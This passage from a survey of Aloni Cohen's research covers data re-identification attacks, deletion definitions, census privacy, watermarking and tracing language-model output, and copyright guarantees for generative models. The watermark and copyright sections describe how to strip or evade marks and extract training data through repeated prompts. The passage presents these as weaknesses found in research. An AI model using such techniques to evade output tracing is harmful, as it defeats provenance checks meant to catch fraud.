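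The team had applied k-anonymity to 17 quasi-identifiers separately. One was the set of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the others combined gender, year of birth and country with enrolment and the number of forum posts in a single course. Nobody had checked what an attacker could learn by combining the quasi-identifiers. Cohen found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique on the combined attributes. Even on the set of courses alone, 245 students were unique, probably because a later stage of the anonymization had deleted some of the rows that matched theirs.

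A student whose record is unique in the table may still not be identifiable, because many students never gave their gender, age or education, and a record with blanks could also match the person an attacker is looking for. Cohen still found 9,125 unique students when he counted every blank as a possible match. He then considered an employer who reads a job applicant's CV and knows which edX certificates the applicant earned. Of the 16,224 students with at least one certificate, such an employer could single out 732, even allowing for blanks. Of those, 333 had also failed a course, which they were unlikely to have listed on a CV.

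Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools. He picked 135 students whose certificates, alone or combined with one demographic detail, made them unique, and looked for matching profiles. He found matches for three students, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. He was roughly 90–95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them because his university's ethics board had told him not to contact the students. Harvard and MIT replaced the data with a heavily redacted version after he reported the first match.

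Three out of 135 is a low yield, and Cohen had chosen easy cases. The yield reflects the limits of LinkedIn's search, his own network there, and gaps in the edX data, so it is weak evidence of how many students a determined attacker could find. But three students are enough to refute the defenders' claim that nobody could show such a failure in data that experts had anonymized under strict rules. The experts had also left course certificates out of every quasi-identifier, even though edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let people display them.

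### The attack on clinical data

Three years later, Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues tested a similar idea on software that hospitals use, in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025). They worked with a network of free clinics in the United States that treats refugees and uninsured people. They criticised downcoding because the attacker has to know the distribution of the data, and because Cohen had tailored each attack to one distribution. They wanted an attack that needed no outside information.

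Chhillar and colleagues attacked ARX, a popular open-source anonymization program, in a mode that lets different groups of records have different levels of detail. In this mode, ARX repeatedly picks the most useful group it can form from the remaining records. Each choice reveals something about the records left over, since ARX would have chosen a better group first if the data had allowed it. They expressed this information as linear constraints and listed every set of original values that satisfied them all.

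On the clinics' records and a second set of health data, they found groups in which the attack cut the number of possible originals by an average factor of between 7 and 39,000. Even a 39,000-fold cut can leave trillions of possibilities. In their own example, a record with ranges of 25, 50 and 100 possible values has 125,000 possible originals, and a group of four such records has about 2 × 10^20. The attack therefore shows that k-anonymity hides less than the published ranges suggest, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover a patient's record. ARX's developers added a warning about the attack to their documentation in August 2025.

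### What it means to delete someone

Cohen and Smith first worked together on fairness. With Canetti, Scheffler and two others, they wrote *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2019), about turning risk scores into yes-or-no decisions. They proved that no general method can make a "yes" equally reliable for every group, but that a system can equalise several measures of error at once if it is allowed to pass some cases to another decision-maker.

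In a later paper, *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), Cohen, Smith and colleagues examined what a company must do when someone invokes the right to erasure, as the GDPR and several US state laws allow. Removing a row from a database is easy, but the company may already have used the row to publish statistics or train a model. The researchers started from a definition by Sanjam Garg and others and called it deletion-as-confidentiality. Under this definition, once a company has deleted Alice's data, neither its records nor anything other people have seen may show that it ever had her data.

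That definition suits private file storage, but no social platform can satisfy it. If Alice posts on a public bulletin board and Bob reads the post, Bob has seen something he would not have seen without her. The definition also requires secrecy even if Alice never asks for deletion, because it doesn't let anyone learn about her before she asks. Another group had loosened the rule so that a company could keep whatever other people had already seen. Under that version, a bulletin board that records who has read each post would never have to delete a post that someone had read.

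Cohen and Smith's group proposed deletion-as-control. Under it, a company may freely use the data of a user, Alice, until she asks for deletion. After that, the company's internal state must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve her. If another user, Bob, copied Alice's post and published it himself, the copy can stay, because Bob's own message explains why the company has it.

The security definition compares two runs of the same system. In the real one, Alice and everyone else use it, and the run ends when the system has processed her deletion request. Let q be the messages that everyone else sent, R the random bits the system used and s its final state. In the hypothetical run, the system receives only q, and uses substitute random bits R′ that a simulator has chosen after seeing q, R and s. The system passes if, whatever Alice and the others do,

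- the hypothetical run also ends in state s, except with probability at most δ; and
- R′ looks like ordinary randomness, so that for every set S, Pr[R′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and the same holds with R and R′ exchanged.

The second condition rules out simulations in which Alice's traces result from an implausible coincidence. A bulletin board passes if it deletes her posts and stores the rest in a way that depends only on the posts that remain, because a gap where her post used to be could reveal that she had posted.

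| Definition | Private file storage | Public bulletin board | Model trained once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-confidentiality | Suitable | Impossible to satisfy | Suitable |
| Keeping what others have seen | Suitable | Can allow no deletion at all | Can allow no deletion at all |
| Machine unlearning | Does not apply | Does not apply | Suitable |
| Deletion-as-control | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |

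Machine unlearning is the usual approach to deletion from trained models. It requires that after a deletion, the model look as if the company had retrained it from scratch without that person's data. Deletion-as-control also allows a company to train a model with differential privacy, destroy the training data, and then ignore every later deletion request. No single person had much influence on the model, so there is almost nothing to remove. The model also stays as accurate no matter how many people request deletion.

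This may seem too generous to the company. If everyone in the training data asks for deletion, machine unlearning requires a model no better than one trained on nothing, while the company can keep a differentially private model unchanged. The guarantee holds for each person separately, but the model still reflects what they had in common. Cohen and colleagues defended this by pointing out that data protection laws generally give people no rights over properly anonymized data. Their defence depends on whether differential privacy counts as proper anonymization, which is legally unsettled.

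### Passing a test instead of telling the truth

With Scheffler and Varia, Cohen also returned to compelled decryption. By then, state supreme courts disagreed about it. The government could make people enter their passwords in Massachusetts but not in Indiana, and could even make people disclose them in New Jersey, but not in Pennsylvania. Scheffler and Varia had already tried a definition from cryptography, in which the government "knows" something if it could produce it itself. Scheffler (2021) explained in *How a cryptographic definition of “knowledge” can help us understand the Fifth Amendment and compelled decryption* that this would keep the government from making people hand over documents it did not know existed.

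In *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022), Cohen, Scheffler and Varia took a different approach, observing that someone who obeys an order implicitly says both "I can do it" and "I did do it". Courts had concentrated on the first statement, but the second is a problem for the foregone conclusion doctrine because the government may not rely on the suspect's honesty.

Their solution is for the government to order a result that it can check. The government specifies a test, such as getting past the login screen to the point where the files are visible, rather than telling a suspect to enter the password. The suspect may do anything that passes. The test is "demonstrable" if the government has evidence that the suspect can pass it in at least one way. Nobody has to trust the suspect, because the test shows whether the suspect has complied. The group also required that the government can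 get what it wanted from any response that passes. This rules out a test that asks for a coin toss to come up heads or tails, which anyone can pass but which gives the government nothing.

Cohen and Park had argued that the government could not compel decryption of a drive with two passwords unless it could tell the real password from the decoy. Under the new framework, the government can order the suspect to unlock the drive, but the suspect may choose either password. If the government has evidence that particular files are on the drive, it can include them in the test, and a decoy password that does not reveal them will fail. The government does not need to know what is on an ordinary encrypted phone, so the framework gives it broad power there. Cohen and colleagues presented the framework as a reasonable and coherent reading of the doctrine, but did not claim it was the correct one.

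### Noise in the census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, adding random noise to most of the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. In March 2021 Alabama sued, arguing that the noise would make the counts unfit for that purpose. Cohen, Canetti and Smith were among 20 experts who supported the Bureau in an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case.

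*Amicus Brief of Data Privacy Experts* (Calo, Canetti and colleagues, 2021) explained why the old methods no longer protected people. Bureau researchers had used a small part of the tables published from the 2010 census to reconstruct a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted. They got 46% of the records exactly right, or 71% allowing for an error of one year in age. By matching these records with commercial data, they correctly identified 52 million people. The brief also cited Cohen and Nissim's attack on Diffix, and reported that after the company updated its product, a slightly modified attack still recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a data set.

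Steve Ruggles, an expert witness, had objected that random guessing would do nearly as well as the Bureau's reconstruction. Calo and colleagues replied that this was true only where many people live close together. In census blocks of 10 to 49 people, the reconstruction was exactly right for over 40% of them, while guessing was right for 12–15%, even though the guesses only had to match age and sex.

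The US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to block the Bureau's plan in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of June 2021, without deciding whether the census needed differential privacy. It held that Alabama had no right to sue under the statute the state relied on, that the individual voters' fears were speculative while the data were still unpublished, and that the plaintiffs had waited too long. They dropped the case that September, according to the Brennan Center.

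Cohen also studied whether Alabama's worry was justified. In *Census TopDown* (2021), he, the mathematician Moon Duchin and two others tested the Bureau's method on reconstructed data for Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with nearly equal populations and analysts could still detect racially polarized voting, which is central to many voting rights cases. In 2024 he and Christian Cianfarani used millions of computer-drawn plans for state legislatures to compare the official 2010 figures with a version the Bureau had processed using its 2020 system. Analysts who ignored the noise could reach wrong conclusions about whether districts were balanced or how many majority-minority districts were possible, but with minor adjustments they could still draw balanced plans and produce the evidence voting rights cases require. Cianfarani and Cohen concluded that Alabama's claim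 appeared unfounded, at least for state legislatures.

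## Chicago since 2022: watermarks, copyright and the present agenda

At Chicago, Cohen belongs to the Department of Computer Science and the Data Science Institute. In 2026 he won a Sloan Research Fellowship, a two-year award of $75,000 for early-career scientists. The University of Chicago said at the time that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Academies had cited his findings on k-anonymity in their reports.

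Cohen's field was also gaining its own institutions. The Symposium on Computer Science and Law first met in 2019, and its organisers accept only papers that combine rigorous reasoning from both disciplines. Two of Cohen's papers appeared there in 2022. One was the paper on compelled decryption with Scheffler and Varia, and the other was on the legal questions that arise when several parties compute on their combined data without showing it to each other. Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) set out the symposium's scope in *SoK*, partly to help tenure committees. The first paper they described as a model was Cohen and Nissim's on singling out.

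### Tracing text to a user

Cohen's watermarking research at Chicago concerns text from language models. The company that runs a model uses a secret key when generating each reply, and can later use the key to recognise the text. For schemes with mathematical proofs, the guarantee covered one prompt and one reply, and held that the company could still detect the mark if the user edited the reply only lightly.

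In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) pointed out that existing definitions guaranteed nothing about text that people produce by sending several prompts, refining them and combining parts of the replies. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn supplied an artificial scheme that shows the gap. It checks whether a prompt already contains a watermark and, if so, replies without one. The scheme meets the old definition, which covers only prompts fixed in advance, but a user who pastes one reply into the next prompt gets unmarked text. The example also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which had claimed that for certain schemes the old guarantee implied the paper's new, stronger one. The corrected version proves directly that one existing scheme, by Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir, meets the stronger definition.

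In that definition, the attacker may send any number of prompts, choosing each after reading the earlier replies, and then produces a text. If the text contains enough of the model's output, the company must detect the mark, except with negligible probability. Some output is too predictable to carry a mark. If someone asks for the Gettysburg Address, the correct reply is the speech itself, and a detector that flagged it would also flag every history book that prints it. Cohen and colleagues therefore count "blocks", stretches unpredictable enough to hold a mark, and ask how many must survive, at least approximately, somewhere in the final text.

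Detecting a watermark may not stop abuse. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot on a dating site to talk lonely people into sending money. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if the site bans the bot, the fraudster can move it to another. If the messages could be traced to an account with the chatbot's provider, the provider could close the account and the police could investigate. The obvious method is to give every user a separate key, but then checking one text would mean trying every key, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

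Cohen and colleagues instead write the user's identity into the text one bit at a time. Each user has an ID of L bits, and the company generates two keys for each position, one for 0 and one for 1. For every block of a reply, the system picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. To read the ID, the company tests the text against all 2L keys. A 28-bit ID is long enough for 180 million users and needs only 56 keys.

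Tracing takes much more text than detection, because random choice repeats some positions before it reaches others. To recover every bit except with probability p, the text needs about

L · (ln L + ln(1/p))

blocks. For a 28-bit ID and a one-in-a-million chance of missing a bit, that is about 480 blocks. One block is still enough to detect that the text came from the model.

Users can also combine their replies, as when three people write a legal brief together. Mixing their text would scramble a plain ID and might produce an innocent person's ID. To prevent this, the researchers used fingerprinting codes, which were designed for tasks like tracing a leaked film. Each reviewer receives a copy with slightly different scenes, and even if several reviewers splice their copies together, the distributor can identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent reviewer. The guarantee holds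 for up to a chosen number of colluders, and the amount of text needed grows slightly faster than the square of that number.

All this depends on the underlying watermark being undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish marked replies from ordinary ones. Otherwise an attacker might recognise which blocks carry which bit and keep only those that reveal a single position. Most watermarks then available were detectable, and for these Cohen and colleagues could guarantee tracing only if the final text contained nearly everything the model had written for the attackers. They acknowledged other researchers' proofs that sufficiently determined and well-equipped attackers can defeat watermarks, but argued that making abuse a little harder is still useful. The scheme cannot trace a fraudster who runs an open model without a watermark.

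### Near access-freeness and how it fails

Cohen's other project on generative models concerns accidental copying. Someone who writes a children's book with a model's help can't compare it with everything in the training data. If the book resembles a copyrighted story, she may be liable even though she has never read that story. To prove copying under US law, the copyright owner must show that the new work is substantially similar to the old one and that the defendant had access to it. Independent creation is allowed, but a model trained on the story could provide the access.

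Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed the first mathematical guarantee against this in 2023, called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work c, they compare the real model p with a "safe" model trained without c. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. It follows that

p(similar to c | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(similar to c | x).

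If k is 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something similar to c, the real model's chance is at most about one in a million.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), first posted in June 2025, Cohen proved that a model can satisfy this definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. One problem is that the inequality limits each reply separately. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a fair coin toss, while the real model answers prompt number j with a coin biased slightly towards the jth bit of the training data. With k = 0.01, the odds are only about 50.35% to 49.65%, but a user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the whole data set.

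The other problem can arise from a single prompt and affects the main algorithm that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed. The algorithm splits the data in two, trains a model on each half, and gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A work that appears in only one half should then be an unlikely output, because the model trained on the other half would hardly ever produce it.

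Building on an observation by Thomas Steinke, Cohen considered what happens if each model also contains a lookup table that returns a work when someone describes its ideas. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so such a prompt copies nothing. If the prompt asks for rhyming advice about getting through life, the model trained on *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* returns that book with probability 1. Suppose the other model returns it with probability one in a billion. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a billion for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the algorithm returns the book every time. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the algorithm's k varies with the prompt. Here 2^k is a billion, and the inequality guarantees only that the probability of copying is at most 1.

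Nobody would build a lookup table into a model meant to avoid copying, and Cohen accepted that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary settings. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi got infringing images from an image generator that used a version of the method. When they prompted it with a training image's original caption, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and choosing the closest of many attempts raised this to 13.64%. Cohen considered this strong evidence of a weakness, but noted that their implementation differed from the published algorithm.

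He calls a training method "tainted" if a user can follow one fixed procedure to copy from any training set with more than 99% probability, knowing only the unprotected ideas of a work in that set. Because the procedure doesn't depend on the training data, the user can't be supplying the copied expression. Any definition of copyright protection should rule out tainted methods, but near access-freeness allows them.

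### The clean room

No useful model can prevent all copying, since a user can paste in a poem and ask for it back. Cohen therefore tries to protect only blameless users, and he bases his test of blame on an industrial practice. A company that wants to make a compatible product may put engineers in a "clean room", where they receive a description of what the original does. Because they never see the original itself, they haven't copied it even if their product turns out similar.

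In the definition, the clean room for a copyrighted work c is a hypothetical setting in which the developer has removed c, and everything derived from it, from the training data. A user is β-blameless if, in every such clean room and whatever else the user knows, the chance of producing something substantially similar to c is at most β. The same limit applies to copyrighted works that were never in the data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user's chance of copying any copyrighted work in reality is at most κ. These probabilities apply to the finished work, after any number of prompts and edits, so the coin-tossing trick no longer works. Cohen also proved that, under mild assumptions, the definition excludes tainted methods.

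Cohen leaves the definition of "substantially similar" to the courts, and his mathematical results hold whatever they decide. But the developer must know which works derive from which.

His main theorem is that differential privacy gives clean-room protection if the data set is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden data set may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. Ordinary deduplication would not remove the parody.

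The proof is short. Removing a work and its derivatives from a golden data set removes at most one item. Differential privacy limits what one item can do: it can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ that many practical versions permit. A β-blameless user therefore copies any particular work in the data with probability at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works in the data, and including β for all the works outside it, gives

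κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

If ε is 5, δ is 0 and N is 200,000, the factor in front of β is about 30 million, since e^5 is about 148. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, and would need a β of about 3 × 10^−9. Stephen King might accept only one in a billion, and would need about 3 × 10^−17. Cohen's own figures for this example, roughly 10^−6 and 10^−15, match the bound only without the factor e^5.

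He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10^−6 or 10^−9, which makes the guarantee barely strong enough for the toast and too weak for the novel. He suggests that King could write without the model. The guarantee is stronger for smaller data sets. With 20,000 works and ε = 1, a user whose β is 10^−9 has at most about a 1-in-18,000 chance of copying. The bound is also pessimistic, because it adds up the risk from every work in the data, even though a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

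### What the critics said

Niva Elkin-Koren and three colleagues had argued, in response to near access-freeness, that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". They considered such methods too strict, because they restrict fair use and the use of ideas and public-domain works, all of which the law permits. They also considered them too lenient, because a protected passage may appear in many training items, and removing one changes little. Cohen agreed with both points but denied that he was trying to reduce copyright to privacy. He wants a condition sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition can work if it is too strict but not if it is too lenient, so he requires golden data. This is a convincing defence of the theorem. The complaint about strictness would matter more if a court or regulator made the condition compulsory, since developers would then have to give up lawful uses.

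Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann objected more specifically that near access-freeness gets the law wrong. A defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that a model without access might have produced the same thing. Cohen conceded this, since the defendant did have access through the real model. Any protection has to come from making similar outputs unlikely. His own definition also refers to an imaginary model without access, but only to derive a limit on how often real users produce similar works, so it doesn't rely on the failed defence. Grimmelmann and others commented on an early draft.

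The dispute has since shifted to whether a model is itself a copy of its training data. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all four of the earlier critics, argued in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that extracting a passage from a model doesn't prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. They recommended judging the risk from outputs, which Cohen's definition also measures. A German court took the opposite view of models in GEMA v. OpenAI. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that if the court's view prevails, the models themselves may infringe, developers who release their weights may face larger damages, and courts could be asked to order models destroyed. Differential privacy limits how far the weights can depend on any one work, but Cohen's theorem covers only what users produce.

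### Who should pay

Cohen thinks a golden data set of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". He suggests using the method to fine-tune an existing model on a smaller collection. The theorem then covers only works in that collection. The definition also requires blameless users to avoid works outside the collection, so a user who accidentally reproduced a novel the original model had memorized would not count as blameless.

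Blamelessness is an even harder problem because nobody, including the user, can check it. The guarantee assumes that people who know many copyrighted works can keep them out of what they make with a model. Cohen admitted that he had no good argument for this assumption. "I can't shake the belief that I could do it," he wrote, adding that people avoid copying every day.

Cohen's proposed indemnification policy assigns responsibility without judging the user's state of mind. The company that provides the model pays for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify. Some companies already indemnify users, but with conditions. OpenAI's terms, for example, exclude output that someone has modified or combined with other products, so a dispute could require reconstructing how the user made the work. Cohen's rule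 puts no conditions on the user, and the company can decide how much to spend on cleaning its data or pass the risk to a supplier.

The proposal concerns what the law should be. Today, copyright infringement is generally a strict liability offence, so a user may be liable without being at fault. Even under Cohen's rule, a blameless user who was unlucky would pay if the data were golden. The theorem limits how often that can happen if the company trained the model with differential privacy.

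### The cost of privacy, and choosing cases to lose

Differential privacy can make learning much harder. In *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024), Cohen, Mark Bun and Rathin Desai compared two ways of learning a rule that sorts data into classes. A private learner learns from a batch of random examples and must satisfy differential privacy with respect to them. An online learner receives examples one at a time, predicts the class of each before the correct class is revealed, and must make only a limited number of mistakes.

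Earlier researchers had shown that a private learner can learn anything an online learner can, without needing many more examples. They had not settled whether the private learner needs much more computing time. Bun, Cohen and Desai proved that it sometimes does. Some rules are easy to learn online, but learning them privately in a feasible amount of time would break certain cryptographic schemes. As in Cohen's work on pseudorandom functions at MIT, the security of encryption limits learning. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 Algorithmic Learning Theory conference. In the University of Chicago's *Assistant Professor Aloni Cohen Receives Prestigious Award for Groundbreaking Research*, Cohen called the result "still very far from the practice of AI".

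He has also applied learning theory to the courts. Strategic litigants bring cases to set precedents. The lawyers in Brown v. Board of Education, for example, sought a precedent that would undermine racial segregation well beyond schools. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which Cohen co-authored, models a high court that decides cases by a fixed rule and lower courts that learn from its decisions. In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and a lower court follows the nearest precedent.

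Suppose the high court finds for plaintiffs in every case below 0.3 and against them in every case above it, but a litigant wants lower courts to draw the line at 0.4. The litigant can bring one case at 0.2, which the plaintiff wins, and another at 0.6, which the plaintiff loses. Lower courts will then draw the line halfway between them, at 0.4, although the high court would rule differently in cases between 0.3 and 0.4. Order and planning also matter. If the litigant starts with a case at 0.45, the plaintiff loses and that sets a precedent. Because no plaintiff can win above 0.3, the line can then never move past 0.375. In other examples, the best move is to bring a case that the litigant wants to win but is certain to lose. Dutz and colleagues cautioned that the model may be too simple to teach anyone anything about real American courts, where judges can also distinguish a precedent or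 notice what a litigant is doing.

Cohen's public remarks about AI have mostly concerned data. In 2024, speaking about how to use data while respecting its subjects and creators, he said that "we mostly don't even understand what the right questions are". Two years later, when he won the Sloan fellowship, he told the University of Chicago that AI, like search engines 20 years ago, is making it easy to find information that had been practically out of reach. He expects AI to shift the focus of people who regulate data from "static databases" to "complex and constantly evolving computational systems". His work with Smith on the right to be forgotten had already taken that approach.
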